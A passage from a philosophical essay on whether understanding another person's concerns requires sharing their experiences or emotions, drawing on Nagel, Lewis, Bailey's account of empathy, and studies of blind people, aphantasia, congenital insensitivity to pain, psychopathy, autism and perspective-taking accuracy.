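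Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay about bats concerns the limits of imagination. Many bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own shrieks. Nagel could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. He thought he could learn from this only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Similarly, he said he had no access to the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth, and that such a person presumably had no access to his.

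Nagel thought that one creature can grasp another's experience if the two are similar enough, and premise 2 depends heavily on how similar they must be. If the neighbour must have had evenings exactly like the widower's, nobody knows what anyone else's experiences are like. Most adults meet the requirement if it is enough to have missed someone in a quiet house, and the difficult cases lie between these two standards.

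### Abilities and testimony

David Lewis agreed that Mary gains something when she sees red, but denied that she learns a new fact. In his view, knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember it, imagine it and recognise it if it comes again. Tasting Vegemite gives someone these abilities for its taste, which only reading about it does not. Lewis thought that having an experience is the only practical way to gain the abilities, but that in principle a surgeon could give them to Mary by making exactly the right changes to her brain, without showing her anything red.

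If Lewis is right, having had an experience is necessary only as a means to knowing what it is like, while being able to imagine it is part of the knowledge itself. His view also makes premise 3 less obvious, because Mary lacks an ability, and people can lack an ability without missing anything important about someone's concern. A person who can't ride a bicycle may understand very well why a friend loves cycling. Defenders of premise 3 could reply that understanding includes the ability to handle new cases. If the neighbour can imagine the silence, she may realise that the widower would rather have a visitor who sits and reads than one who talks.

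Earl Conee objected to Lewis that someone who is looking at red knows what it is like to see it, even if they cannot imagine it. People with aphantasia may be real examples. They can recognise red, but many say they cannot picture it. It would be odd to tell them they don't know what red looks like.

Premise 2 also implies that nobody can learn what an experience is like just by being told. Yet people read books such as Karl Marlantes's *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently to find out. Yuri Cath argues that knowing what something is like comes in stronger and weaker forms, and that testimony can provide some of the weaker ones. A reader who has been in a bad car crash, for example, might use Marlantes's descriptions to adapt his own memory of fear. Another reader might learn only that combat is frightening in some ways and exhilarating in others.

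Paul could answer that the second reader knows some facts about combat but still has no idea what it is like. This dispute is partly about how to use the phrase "what it is like". Whether the reader can use the information, for example to see why a veteran might miss the war, matters more for understanding a concern. Testimony can also correct people who have had the experience. A widow who found her silent house restful may assume that the widower finds his restful too, until he tells her otherwise.

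### Building an unfamiliar experience from familiar ones

Amy Kind thinks people can imagine more unfamiliar experiences than Nagel and Paul allow. In what she calls imaginative scaffolding, people put together an unfamiliar experience from parts of familiar ones. Someone who has never tasted a certain fruit might combine a strawberry's tartness with a banana's sweetness. Bailey (2022) explains in *Empathy, Sensibility, and the Novelist's Imagination* that Kind thinks the same method works for climbing Everest or falling in love. Christiana Werner defends a related view about what readers can learn from literature. *Temperature, Color and the Brain* points out that even Mary has something to start from, since she sees black, white and grey using the same cells in the eye that let other people see colour, but it is hard to see how she could imagine red by combining shades of grey.

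Julia Langkau applies scaffolding to people who care about different things. Someone who is bored by hockey but loves the summer Olympics could imagine feeling that love for hockey. Bailey thinks this captures only part of the experience. She imagines a combative fan who loves hockey for its shoving and slamming, and a meek aesthete who loves rhythmic gymnastics for its elegance. The aesthete can remember the giddy feeling in her chest when she watches gymnastics, and correctly suppose that the fan feels something similar. But the fan also sees hockey as admirable because it is violent, and hockey has nothing the aesthete has ever admired in sport. If she imagined adding something she does admire, such as players pausing to wave ribbons, it would ruin the game for the fan.

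Bailey uses "sensibility" to mean what a person tends to notice and how it strikes them emotionally. Unlike Mary, the aesthete has had plenty of experiences, but her sensibility has shaped all of them. Justin D'Arms similarly doubts that someone quick to laugh could imaginatively share an easily offended person's irritation, even if they can predict it. In a shorter piece, Bailey discusses an objection from Peter Goldie. A puppy just looks frightening to timid people, without their reasoning that they should fear it because they are timid. A bolder person has to keep the other's timidity in mind as a fact, and so does not see the puppy as the timid person does.

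Bailey answers that most of us have more than one sensibility. A bold person starts to notice every creak and rustle if a stranger has just threatened her, and a solemn person may become playful among old friends. Bailey suggests that novels can cause similar shifts by controlling what readers notice. When Emma Bovary arrives at a ball, Flaubert describes the candlelight on the silver, the cut crystal and the sugar that seems whiter than elsewhere. Even a reader who would prefer a bowl of onion soup has to attend to the luxury as Emma does. Bailey also thinks that people's sensibilities may differ less than they expect, and that fiction can reveal this. She admits that we can't change our sensibility at will, and that most of us may be unable to adopt very monstrous or very saintly outlooks.

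This is a plausible account of moods and novels, but it helps only people who already have a suitable sensibility to draw on. Maibom, in *Perspectives are subjective, but not private*, distinguishes two reasons we can fail to understand someone. We may not have considered what their situation is like for them, or we may have too little experience or information. Taking their perspective helps only with the first problem.

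### What people born blind know about colour

Studies of people who lack a common experience can test premise 2. John Locke told of a blind man who thought he had finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Empiricist philosophers, who trace knowledge to the senses, expected people born blind to have only shallow knowledge of colour. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University examined this expectation in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021).

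*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study that compared 20 adults born blind with 19 sighted adults. When the researchers asked for a common colour of bananas, only half of the blind participants said yellow, while nearly all the sighted participants did. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, but thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar judgements about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems used for power, which no participant could have seen or read about. When they explained why objects like stop signs have their colours, about half of each group mentioned convention and about a quarter mentioned visibility.

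In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) studied how blind people make such inferences. They asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours would help one object serve its purpose but would be useless or distracting in the other, as with a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups expected the first kind to have more colours, and the size of the difference was statistically the same.

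The researchers also measured how closely each person's estimates correlated with the average estimates of a separate sighted group, where 1 means the same ranking of objects and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.59 for blind participants and 0.72 for sighted ones. Their explanations also differed. A sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

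People born blind know some facts about colour because others have told them, and infer many more from what objects are for. Some less obvious associations also seem not to require sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life judged red heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that people with this milder condition link colours with emotions much as others do, even when they see only the colour words.

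People born blind presumably don't know what red looks like, and none of these experiments tests for that knowledge. The researchers also didn't ask about anyone's concerns. Suppose a painter is losing his colour vision. A blind friend can understand that he may lose his income and his confidence, and can probably give him better advice than a sighted friend. She may not know what he misses when he looks at an orange that now looks grey to him. If that loss is a large part of what upsets him, premise 3 implies that she doesn't understand a large part of his concern. But she understands nearly all of it if he mostly fears being unable to work.

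Hauptman and colleagues also gave their task to a text-only version of GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2023. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted participants, so it had learned some of the same information from text alone. It explained its answer about instruction manuals by referring to "most I've seen", although it had never seen one. An LLM can learn such phrases from people who have had an experience, so using them is poor evidence that it has had the experience itself.

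### Empathy without mental images

People with aphantasia test a different part of premise 2. They have had the relevant experiences, such as sadness and fear, but they cannot picture another person's situation. If people need mental images to know what someone else is going through, those with aphantasia should have trouble knowing it.

Monzel, Keidel and Reuter (2023), in *Is it really empathy?*, compared how vividly 2,232 people could picture things with their answers to an empathy questionnaire. They then presented situations, in pictures and in matching written descriptions, to 112 people with aphantasia and 120 without it. People with more vivid imagery reported more empathy when the material was verbal, but not when it was visual. In *The role of visual imagery in story reading*, 47 people with aphantasia also felt less sympathy for the characters in a short story than 51 matched controls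 did. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports that people with aphantasia have a weaker fear response when they read frightening material.

The simplest explanation is that mental images help written descriptions move readers. People with aphantasia don't need to picture a scene when a photograph shows it. They know what distress is like from their own lives and can infer from a description that someone is distressed, but the description may move them less than it moves other readers. These studies mostly measured how moved people said they were, so they don't show whether people with aphantasia are worse at working out what someone feels or why.

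Evidence on whether mental imagery helps people recognise feelings is mixed. Monzel, Karneboge and Reuter (2024), in *Affective processing in aphantasia and potential overlaps with alexithymia*, concluded that it helps people to recognise emotions in themselves and others. Delem and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Relationship Between Visual Imagery and Alexithymia Breaks When Imagery Is Absent*, pooled questionnaires from five studies with 1,478 participants, including data from the 2024 study. Alexithymia, or difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, was more common among people with weak imagery than among those with vivid imagery. But the 147 people with no visual imagery scored about the same as people with typical imagery. They may have other ways of keeping track of their feelings, which people with weak imagery never develop.

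These results count against the view that understanding people requires visual images, but not against the view that it requires experiential imagination in general. Someone may imagine an experience through sound, bodily feeling or a trace of emotion, and nobody could picture the widower's silence.

### How people who feel no pain judge the pain of others

Pain is a better test than colour of whether people can understand a concern without having had the experience, because how pain feels is usually a large part of why it matters. A few people have congenital insensitivity to pain and feel none when they cut or burn themselves. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared people with this condition to controls in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006).

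When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients rated the pain much as the controls did. They were also about as likely to infer pain from a facial expression. But when the researchers showed video clips of injuries without any sign of how the injured person reacted, the patients gave lower and more variable ratings than the controls, and found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

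The patients know which kinds of injury hurt because people have told them, and they can infer pain from a grimace. They may lack an immediate sense of how bad an injury is when nobody cries out, which could matter a great deal to a father with the condition whose child has fallen and gone quiet. The result gives some support to premise 2, or at least to the importance of experience, because the patients had the general knowledge but applied it less well to the clips. However, the patients varied widely, and their judgements of pain were strongly related to their emotional empathy, unlike those of the controls. The researchers concluded that a person does not necessarily need a normal experience of pain to perceive and empathise with it in others.

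A brain-imaging study by Danziger's group suggests how some patients manage this. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, reports that 13 patients and 13 controls watched videos of injuries and pained faces. In both groups, the videos activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two brain areas previously linked to pain. The patients could not have been replaying their own pain. Danziger's team suggested that these areas, which are also active during grief and social rejection, may respond to the unpleasant emotional meaning of what people see. Among the patients only, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire had more activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective. The patients may therefore have been using emotional pain to understand physical pain, which is close to what Kind means by scaffolding. In Science News'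 *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, the neuroscientist Marco Loggia suggests that the same areas may help a man understand menstrual pain, or a person empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail.

Some people with the condition still find this difficult. In Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a man who has never felt pain says, "It is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself." He remembers standing and breaking his own fingers as a child because his parents would not give him crisps before dinner, so he knows what it is like to be desperately frustrated. A friend with chronic back pain could ask him to imagine that frustration lasting all day, with no way to end it. He would still not know how her back feels, but he might understand better why she has stopped making plans.

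He can do this because he has other bad experiences to draw on. Everyone in these studies likewise lacks one kind of experience or imagery but has many others. If an LLM has no experiences, it has nothing of its own from which to build an idea of pain.

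## Whether one must feel what matters to another

Somebody can know what an experience is like and still find another person's feeling absurd. Suppose the widower has a brother who also lost his wife and dreaded quiet evenings for a year afterwards, so he knows what that dread is like. But the brother gave away everything his wife owned within a month. When he hears that the widower shouted at a dealer over an old piano, he can tell that the widower is hurt but can't see what there is to be hurt about.

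Bailey thinks the brother lacks humane understanding and can get it only through empathy. In *Empathy with vicious perspectives*, Bailey (2021) uses "empathy" more narrowly than most people do. She means imagining another person's situation from their position and feeling an emotion that matches theirs, or at least harmonises with it. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, who called it sympathy.

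Smith described an observer who meets a mother soon after her child's death. The observer sees from her face that she is sad and learns why. He then imagines losing a child of his own, one he had expected to outlive him, and begins to feel grief. Bailey stresses that this grief is a real emotion and not a guess about what the observer would feel. The observer doesn't wail or tear his clothes, because he knows his own loss is imaginary.

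### Seeing that an emotion makes sense

Bailey's reasons for thinking that only empathy will do come to this:

1. An emotion such as grief or anger presents its object as having a certain value, for example as a terrible loss or an insult.
2. To see for oneself that an emotion makes sense, one has to see its object in that light.
3. One can see the object in that light only by feeling the emotion, about either a real situation or an imagined one.
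4. When the emotion is someone else's, this means feeling it while imagining the situation from their position, which is empathy.
5. So only empathy gives humane understanding.

An emotion can make sense without being right. In one of Bailey's examples, a woman has settled down to popcorn and television when a friend phones. She had promised to help the friend move house and forgot. She is annoyed, though she knows she shouldn't be, since the friend is asking only for what she promised. Her annoyance still makes sense to her, because the couch looks inviting and the errand looks like a burden. If she complained to a second friend who was too good to imagine finding a promise irksome, that friend could say only that such feelings are common in people of her sort. Bailey thinks this would be disappointing to hear, because the second friend would see the annoyance only as predictable.

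In the piano example, the neighbour may work out that an offer of money would insult a man in mourning. By Bailey's standard, she has humane understanding of the widower only if the dealer's offer also strikes her as insulting when she imagines hearing it. The friend at the funeral, who feels some of the loss and finds the grief fitting, has this understanding too. If the argument works, the improved dealer could study bereaved households for the rest of his life without getting any closer to humane understanding, and so could a machine that had no feelings.

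Some critics of Stueber reach a similar view for a different reason. They object that re-enacting a person's reasons leaves out the felt side of emotional actions. Suppose that after the dealer leaves, the widower slams the piano lid so hard that it cracks. He loves the piano and had no wish to damage it, so it is hard to find a belief and a desire that would make this sensible. Someone who imagines his anger and feels a little of it may see at once why he did it. The dealer's explanation, that angry people slam things, is true and would even have let him predict a slam. But it treats the widower's anger as a cause of the slam without describing how things looked to him while he was angry.

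### Judging an emotion fitting without feeling it

Bailey accepts that premise 1 has exceptions. If the widower feels flat for weeks, his general malaise may not present anything in particular as good or bad, so there may be nothing for a friend to see as he sees it. Premise 2 is close to a definition of humane understanding. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which seems to have counterexamples.

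A doctor can tell a frightened father that anyone would be frightened, and mean it, while she calmly listens to his child's breathing. Bailey can answer that judging an emotion appropriate is different from finding it intelligible in her sense, and a note in *Empathy with vicious perspectives* allows that people can endorse attitudes that are not intelligible to them. So the doctor may know that the father's fear is appropriate without seeing the situation as frightening at that moment. She would be like someone who knows a joke is funny because everybody laughed, but doesn't get it.

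But people can also get a joke without being amused. A comedian who has told the same joke four hundred times no longer finds it funny, but she still knows which word makes it work and how to change it for a different audience. Similarly, a man may no longer be angry with his former business partner ten years after a quarrel, yet still see clearly why he was. A defender of premise 3 could reply that both of them once had the feeling. That is plausible, but it makes feeling necessary only for acquiring this sort of understanding. That requirement would still exclude anyone who had never felt anything.

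Bailey gives an example that suggests the opposite. A former fan of pop punk remembers adoring it and thinking himself a rebel, but now the music sounds silly and he can't hear what he used to hear in it. He has lost both the feeling and his grasp of it. He may differ from the man who quarrelled because that man still believes his partner treated him badly, while the former fan no longer values what he valued at fifteen. If so, people can still understand an emotion as long as they can see the value it responds to. Feeling the emotion is the usual way to see that value, but it may not be the only way.

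Testimony is a harder case for Bailey. Dinishak (2023), in *Empathy, Like-mindedness, and Autism*, quotes Matt, an autistic man whose mother took him through a car wash when he was a schoolboy. He was terrified and could not explain why. The brushes sounded to him like intense machine-gun fire. Once we know this, his terror makes complete sense, and most of us will understand it without being at all afraid. Bailey could say that we have only inferred that gunfire is frightening. But then it is hard to say what we are missing, since we know what he heard and why it scared him, and we could guess that a pneumatic drill might scare him too. Or she could say that we felt fear too faint to notice. That may be true, but if a feeling that nobody notices is enough, it is hard to see how anyone could test the premise.

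Bailey's best reply uses the example of a spider. We can suppose that a spider is menacing without feeling any emotion, but she doubts that we can picture it as menacing, the way a terrified person sees it, and still feel nothing. This is again the difference between supposing and imagining, and a picture formed without feeling does seem to lack something. Still, an experienced climber can look over an edge and see the drop as deadly while feeling calm. So seeing something as dangerous doesn't always take fear, even if seeing it as menacing does.

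The philosophers Monika Betzler and Simon Keller argue that some emotions, such as outrage, depend so closely on a belief that nobody can share the emotion without sharing the belief. Suppose the widower is angry partly because he believes the dealer once cheated his wife over a violin. The neighbour has seen the receipt and knows the dealer paid a fair price. If Betzler and Keller are right, she can't feel the widower's outrage while she remembers the receipt, so by Bailey's argument she can't humanely understand it.

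On Bailey's account, an empathetic emotion responds to a thought about how the other person takes things to be. The neighbour might therefore feel the widower's outrage even though she knows the dealer is honest, just as readers feel outrage at villains who never existed. This may be harder with a real dealer standing in the hall, and she may manage only the judgement that she too would be furious if he had cheated her. That judgement still lets her understand the widower's outrage fairly well. She knows what it is about, why it is so strong, and that showing him the receipt might end it.

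This makes it less clear what humane understanding adds. Bailey agrees that a person can learn to predict feelings they cannot share, though it takes more effort than imagining them. Her main argument for the importance of humane understanding is that people suffer without it. She imagines a worker who discovers a sloppy manufacturing process at his plant that may be putting many lives at risk. If he reports it, he may lose his salary and his friendships with his colleagues. He knows what he should do but is in agony about it. A confidante gently tells him that she has tried to imagine his position, and that only exposing the truth appeals to her at all. Bailey thinks he would feel lonelier.

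He probably would, and that is a good reason to want friends who can empathise. But it isn't evidence that the confidante knows less about him than another friend would, since she may know exactly which losses he fears and how likely he is to keep quiet. He misses having a companion who sees things his way, which Bailey counts as a kind of understanding as well as a comfort. Functionalists would ask what he could expect her to get wrong about him.

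### Empathy with vicious outlooks

The confidante in this example fails to empathise because she is too good, and Bailey thinks this reveals a puzzle about virtue. According to a tradition that begins with Aristotle, bad options do not tempt a virtuous person. The philosopher John McDowell calls this "silencing". When a virtuous person sees what a situation requires, considerations that would otherwise favour doing something else stop counting as reasons at all. Bailey illustrates this with a stall of expensive pears whose seller isn't paying attention. An ordinary shopper might be tempted to pocket one but decide not to. A thoroughly honest shopper never sees the pears as an opportunity for theft, although she would happily take one if they were free.

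Virtue therefore seems to limit empathy. A man who gloats over a rival's failure sees it as delightful. If a virtuous person can only see another's suffering as sad, she cannot see the failure as he does, even in imagination, so his gloating will not be intelligible to her. Bailey argues that exempting imagination because nobody acts on it would need further justification, since on McDowell's view virtue depends on how things look to a person as well as on what they do.

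But Bailey also thinks that virtuous people are good at meeting others' needs, and that we sometimes need others to empathise with feelings we aren't proud of. So virtue appears both to prevent empathy with bad outlooks and to require it. She is mostly thinking of minor faults such as envy and laziness, and she accepts that it may be better for us if nobody empathises with our monstrous feelings.

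She considers two solutions. The first is that virtuous people might keep their earlier, less admirable ways of seeing things and return to them when a friend needs it, as someone might go back to the French they spoke as a child. Goldie would deny that anyone can do this, since he thinks we can only see things through our present sensibility. This solution would also permit too much, because a virtuous person could then delight in the thought of murdering a child as long as she was empathising with a murderer. The second is a division of labour, in which the virtuous leave this need to their more flawed friends. It requires giving up the common belief that the best response to any need is the one a perfectly virtuous person would make.

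Sofroni (2025) argues in *Empathy and virtue* that the puzzle assumes too severe a picture of virtue. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus prays in the garden of Gethsemane to be spared his suffering, and then accepts it. Readers generally see this as a sign of his humanity and do not think less of him. Sofroni concludes that good people can mind very much what they suffer or give up by doing right, and can therefore share the worker's distress. They never waver about what to do, but wavering is not an emotion, so nobody could empathise with it anyway.

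This is convincing about the worker, who stands to lose things worth having, but it helps less with gloating. Bailey had already considered the idea that virtuous people can feel torn between real goods, and pointed out that it does not explain how they could empathise with someone's pleasure at a rival's failure.

In *Empathy for the devil* (2011), the philosopher Adam Morton describes a wider problem, a "blinkering effect to decency". People who have ruled out certain acts for themselves find it hard to imagine wanting to do them, so those who commit atrocities come to seem alien. Morton thinks this makes many important human actions harder to understand. Bailey is less worried. She sees no reason why a kind person couldn't learn from study what cruel people tend to think and do, although detective stories often feature an investigator who catches murderers by consulting his own dark side.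 If she is right, empathy isn't necessary for predicting what cruel people do, and probably isn't necessary for explaining much of it either.

Engisch and Langkau argue in *Empathizing across sensibilities* that we are not confined to our own sensibilities. They think people share a general capacity to respond emotionally to the world, partly inborn and partly cultural, and that individual temperament only modifies it. So the gymnastics lover who is bored by hockey can begin with its speed and coordination, which appeal to almost everyone. She can also include admiration in what she imagines, instead of imagining a match and waiting to see whether she admires it. If this were impossible, they say, people who dislike peppermint ice cream could not imagine what it is like to enjoy it.

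Their first suggestion seems to miss Bailey's point, because someone who comes to admire the coordination still doesn't see what the fan sees in the violence. The second suggestion is more promising. The peppermint example shows that some tastes are easy to imagine without sharing them, at least for people who enjoy other sweet things. With hockey, though, the gymnastics lover may only be supposing admiration, not imagining it. If she pictures players slamming into the boards and adds the thought that this is splendid, she may still see nothing splendid about it.

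Engisch and Langkau also quote Johann Chapoutot, a historian of Nazi ideology, who warns that regarding the Nazis as madmen or monsters makes it impossible to study the world they lived in. He insists that they too lived "within a universe of meaning and values". A reader of such a history can learn how Nazi doctrine made murder look like a duty to people who accepted it, and can then explain why some of them were proud of what they did. Most readers will not feel any of that pride, even in imagination, but it would be strange to say they have therefore failed to understand it. They lack humane understanding of the perpetrators but have a good deal of other kinds of understanding.

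### Whether bias makes empathy dispensable

The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have both argued against relying on empathy in moral life. According to Bailey's *Empathy with vicious perspectives*, Bloom holds that empathy does more moral harm than good, partly because our capacity for it is so limited and uneven. We empathise more readily with people who are close to us or like us. The widower's friend may spend a week consoling him and never think about the bereaved family across town who speak another language. Prinz argues similarly, although Bailey finds it unclear whether the empathy Prinz criticises has to involve taking anyone's perspective.

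Their evidence bears mainly on whether empathy is a good guide to whom we should help. It doesn't show whether we could understand people without empathy, because a faculty can be biased and still be the only one that can do a certain job. Memory, for example, is biased towards vivid events and tends to be biased in our own favour. We would know very little about our own past without it, so we keep using it and check it against letters, photographs and what other people recall. People can check their empathy too, by asking questions and by spending time with those they find hard to imagine. Riana Betzler (2023), in *How the case against empathy overreaches*, likewise objects that the critics move too quickly from evidence about how empathy works to conclusions about the role it ought to have.

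Bias creates a problem for anyone who accepts Bailey's argument. If humane understanding comes only from empathy, and empathy comes easily only with people like ourselves, then most of us humanely understand few people. Bias is also a good reason to prefer another method where one is available. A judge who has to compensate two bereaved families would do better to list what each has lost than to compare how sad they make her. But she can make that list only because she already knows that losing a parent or a home is terrible. Bloom and Prinz would have to show that she could know this without ever having felt anything for anyone, and evidence of bias doesn't show that.

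### Psychopathy and autism

People who feel little for others offer a more direct test. Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion and lack of guilt. Some people with these traits read others well enough to deceive and exploit them. If we must feel something about other people's suffering to grasp that it matters, then psychopathic people's grasp of right and wrong should be abnormal in some way.

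In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested this using the distinction between moral and conventional rules, which most children draw early in life. They say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. Blair asked offenders with and without psychopathy about breaking both kinds of rule. The offenders without psychopathy drew the usual distinction, but those with psychopathy largely failed to, and were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong.

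Blair had expected the psychopathic offenders to treat moral rules as conventions. Instead, they treated conventions as moral rules, saying that breaking one would be wrong even with permission. Perhaps they could not tell the difference, but they were in custody and may have thought it wise to condemn everything.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl published a version of the test designed to deal with this problem. Offenders had to sort the acts into the two kinds, so they could not condemn them all. Their overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some features of psychopathy were related to their performance, and so was intelligence. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. In 2018, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld pooled the research on psychopathy and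 moral judgement and found only weak links between the two.

The later results suggest that people can learn which acts are morally wrong without feeling much for the victims. This counts against the claim that people must feel what matters to others in order to identify it. It is not strong evidence against Bailey, because a person could sort the acts correctly by remembering which ones make other people indignant. Blair's finding about explanations is closer to her concern. Someone who says that hitting is wrong but never mentions that it hurts may know the rule without seeing its point, or may see the point and not care. A sorting task would not reveal which.

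The philosopher Jeanette Kennett compares psychopathy with autism. Many autistic people find it difficult to work out what others are thinking or feeling. If morality depended on taking other people's perspectives, Kennett argues, they should be less morally concerned than psychopathic people, who often read others well. But many autistic people care a great deal about treating others properly, and some work out explicit rules for doing so because they can't rely on intuition. Kennett concludes that a moral agent is someone moved by the thought that another person's interests give them a reason to act, and that empathy is not essential to this. Her view is in the spirit of Immanuel Kant, who based morality on reason.

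Her examples show that moral concern can exist without easy perspective-taking. They are weaker evidence that it can exist without feeling, since an autistic person who struggles to tell why someone is crying may still be very upset by the crying. The difficulty may be mutual. Dinishak argues that non-autistic people may be unable to understand some autistic people's reasons.

Suppose one of the wife's former pupils is autistic and can't tell from the widower's face what he feels about the piano. She asks him, and he says that he can't bear strangers touching it and that Thursdays are bad because his wife used to teach then. The pupil writes this down. From then on she visits on Thursdays and steers other guests to chairs away from the piano. She may never imagine his grief or feel any of it, but she knows what matters to him and roughly why, and she acts on it more reliably than his brother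 does.

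## Whether perspective-taking makes people more accurate

The pupil learns what matters to the widower by asking him, while the neighbour imagines herself in his position. If imagination is the only workable way to understand people, those who use it should be right about others more often than those who don't. Psychologists have tested this, mostly by telling some participants to take another person's perspective and then checking whether their guesses about that person are right.

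Researchers need a record of what someone thought or felt to check a guess about it. The psychologist William Ickes developed the best-known method, which measures what he called empathic accuracy. He filmed people in conversation and then showed each of them the recording. They stopped it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, and wrote down what it was. An observer later watched the same recording, paused at the same places, and guessed what the person had written. Raters then scored how closely each guess matched.

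Other researchers test how accurately people judge the strength of feelings. In *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024), viewers watched people talk about emotional events and rated from moment to moment how strongly the speaker felt. The speakers had also rated themselves, and a viewer's accuracy score was the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

Both methods treat the person's own report as correct. That report is usually the best evidence, but if the widower doesn't recognise his own shame about mocking his wife's playing, an observer who detects it will get a lower score.

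### Taking a perspective and asking for it

Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran the largest test, a set of 25 experiments reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They first described some of their tests to 336 people, about two-thirds of whom expected perspective-taking to improve accuracy.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They named the emotion in a photograph of a face, a posture or a pair of eyes, or watched a video and judged whether a smile was genuine or an answer true. One group was told to put themselves in the other person's shoes "as if you were that person", while a control group got no special instructions. Among the 1,103 people in these two groups, the perspective-takers did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small difference. In one experiment, they identified 17.9 of 24 faces correctly on average, against 18.9 for the control group.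 The results were inconsistent, and one of the three experiments on fake smiles significantly favoured perspective-taking.

A photograph of a stranger gives people little information to base their imagining on. In most of the next nine experiments, participants therefore judged a romantic partner or someone they had just met and talked to. They predicted which activities, films or jokes the other person would like, or which opinions that person would agree with. Perspective-taking still made errors slightly larger on one measure of accuracy, and it made no reliable difference on two others. Over all 25 experiments, it lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32).

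The participants seem to have followed the instructions. In the first 15 experiments, perspective-takers reported trying harder to consider the other person's view, and they took longer to answer. They also became less egocentric. In one task, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out, and her sister moves it to a red one. Readers who took Vicki's perspective thought she was less likely to look in the red container. Perspective-taking helps in this task because the likely mistake is forgetting that Vicki doesn't know the violin was moved.

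However, being less egocentric doesn't always make people more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed they agreed about everything. A friend who loved hearing the widower's wife play might judge the widower's feelings less accurately if he set his own aside.

The last experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". Perspective-takers first spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life from their partner's point of view. Other participants spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

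| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right | Correlation with partner's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy (control) | 4.9 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| Took the partner's perspective | 4.0 | 13.5 | 0.39 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 | 0.66 and 0.65 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.81 |

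Asking made people much more accurate but hardly more confident. Everyone greatly overestimated how well they had done.

This comparison puts imagination at a disadvantage, because the people who asked had just heard the answers, whereas writing about a partner's breakfast and journey to work reveals little about their views on Paris. People who asked about half the statements were more accurate on that half but no better than the control group on the other, because the opinions in the questionnaire have little to do with one another. So they learned separate facts, and the experiment doesn't show that they came to understand their partners better.

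A bigger difficulty is that people in the control groups were also trying to work out what someone else thought, and some presumably used their imagination without being told to. The experiments therefore test whether telling people to use their imagination makes them more accurate, and don't show how accurate they would be without using it.

Some of the experiments included a group told to base their predictions on their own answers, as if the other person saw everything as they did. This group was not significantly less accurate than the control group. A simulation theorist could welcome this result, since these people were using their own minds as models. But they did not adjust for how the other person differed from them, which most people would regard as the main part of taking someone's perspective.

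Being an empathetic person may not help much either. In *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, participants judged another person's preferences about health and goods, and their scores on an empathy questionnaire did not predict their accuracy.

### Imagining oneself and imagining the other person

Taking someone's perspective can mean imagining how you would feel in their situation or how they feel in it. In 1997, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues played students a radio interview with Katie Banks, a young woman who was caring for her younger brother and sister after their parents died. Students who imagined how Katie felt mostly reported sympathy. Those who imagined how they would feel in her place also reported sympathy, but with more personal distress.

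Claus Lamm, Batson and the neuroscientist Jean Decety found a similar difference in 2007, using videos of patients who seemed to be in pain from a medical treatment. Participants who imagined being the patient were more distressed than those who imagined the patient's feelings, and had more activity in brain areas that respond to pain. Both experiments show that the two kinds of imagining have different emotional effects, but neither tested whether participants were right about what the other person felt.

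In two of their experiments with couples, Eyal and colleagues compared the accuracy of two ways of taking a partner's perspective. Some participants imagined what they would think if they were their partner. Others focused on the partner, recalling what he or she had said and done or picturing his or her reactions. Neither approach was reliably more accurate. In one experiment, people who imagined being their partner predicted on average 6.0 of 21 opinions exactly, compared with 4.9 in the control group. This is one of the few results in favour of perspective-taking, but it did not recur when the researchers used the same statements with new couples.

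### Predicting from a stranger's report

Imagination can also be a poor guide to one's own future feelings. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) describes two experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. In the first, with 25 participants, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile, which gave them plenty to help them imagine the date. Others learned only how much another woman, a stranger to them, had enjoyed meeting him.

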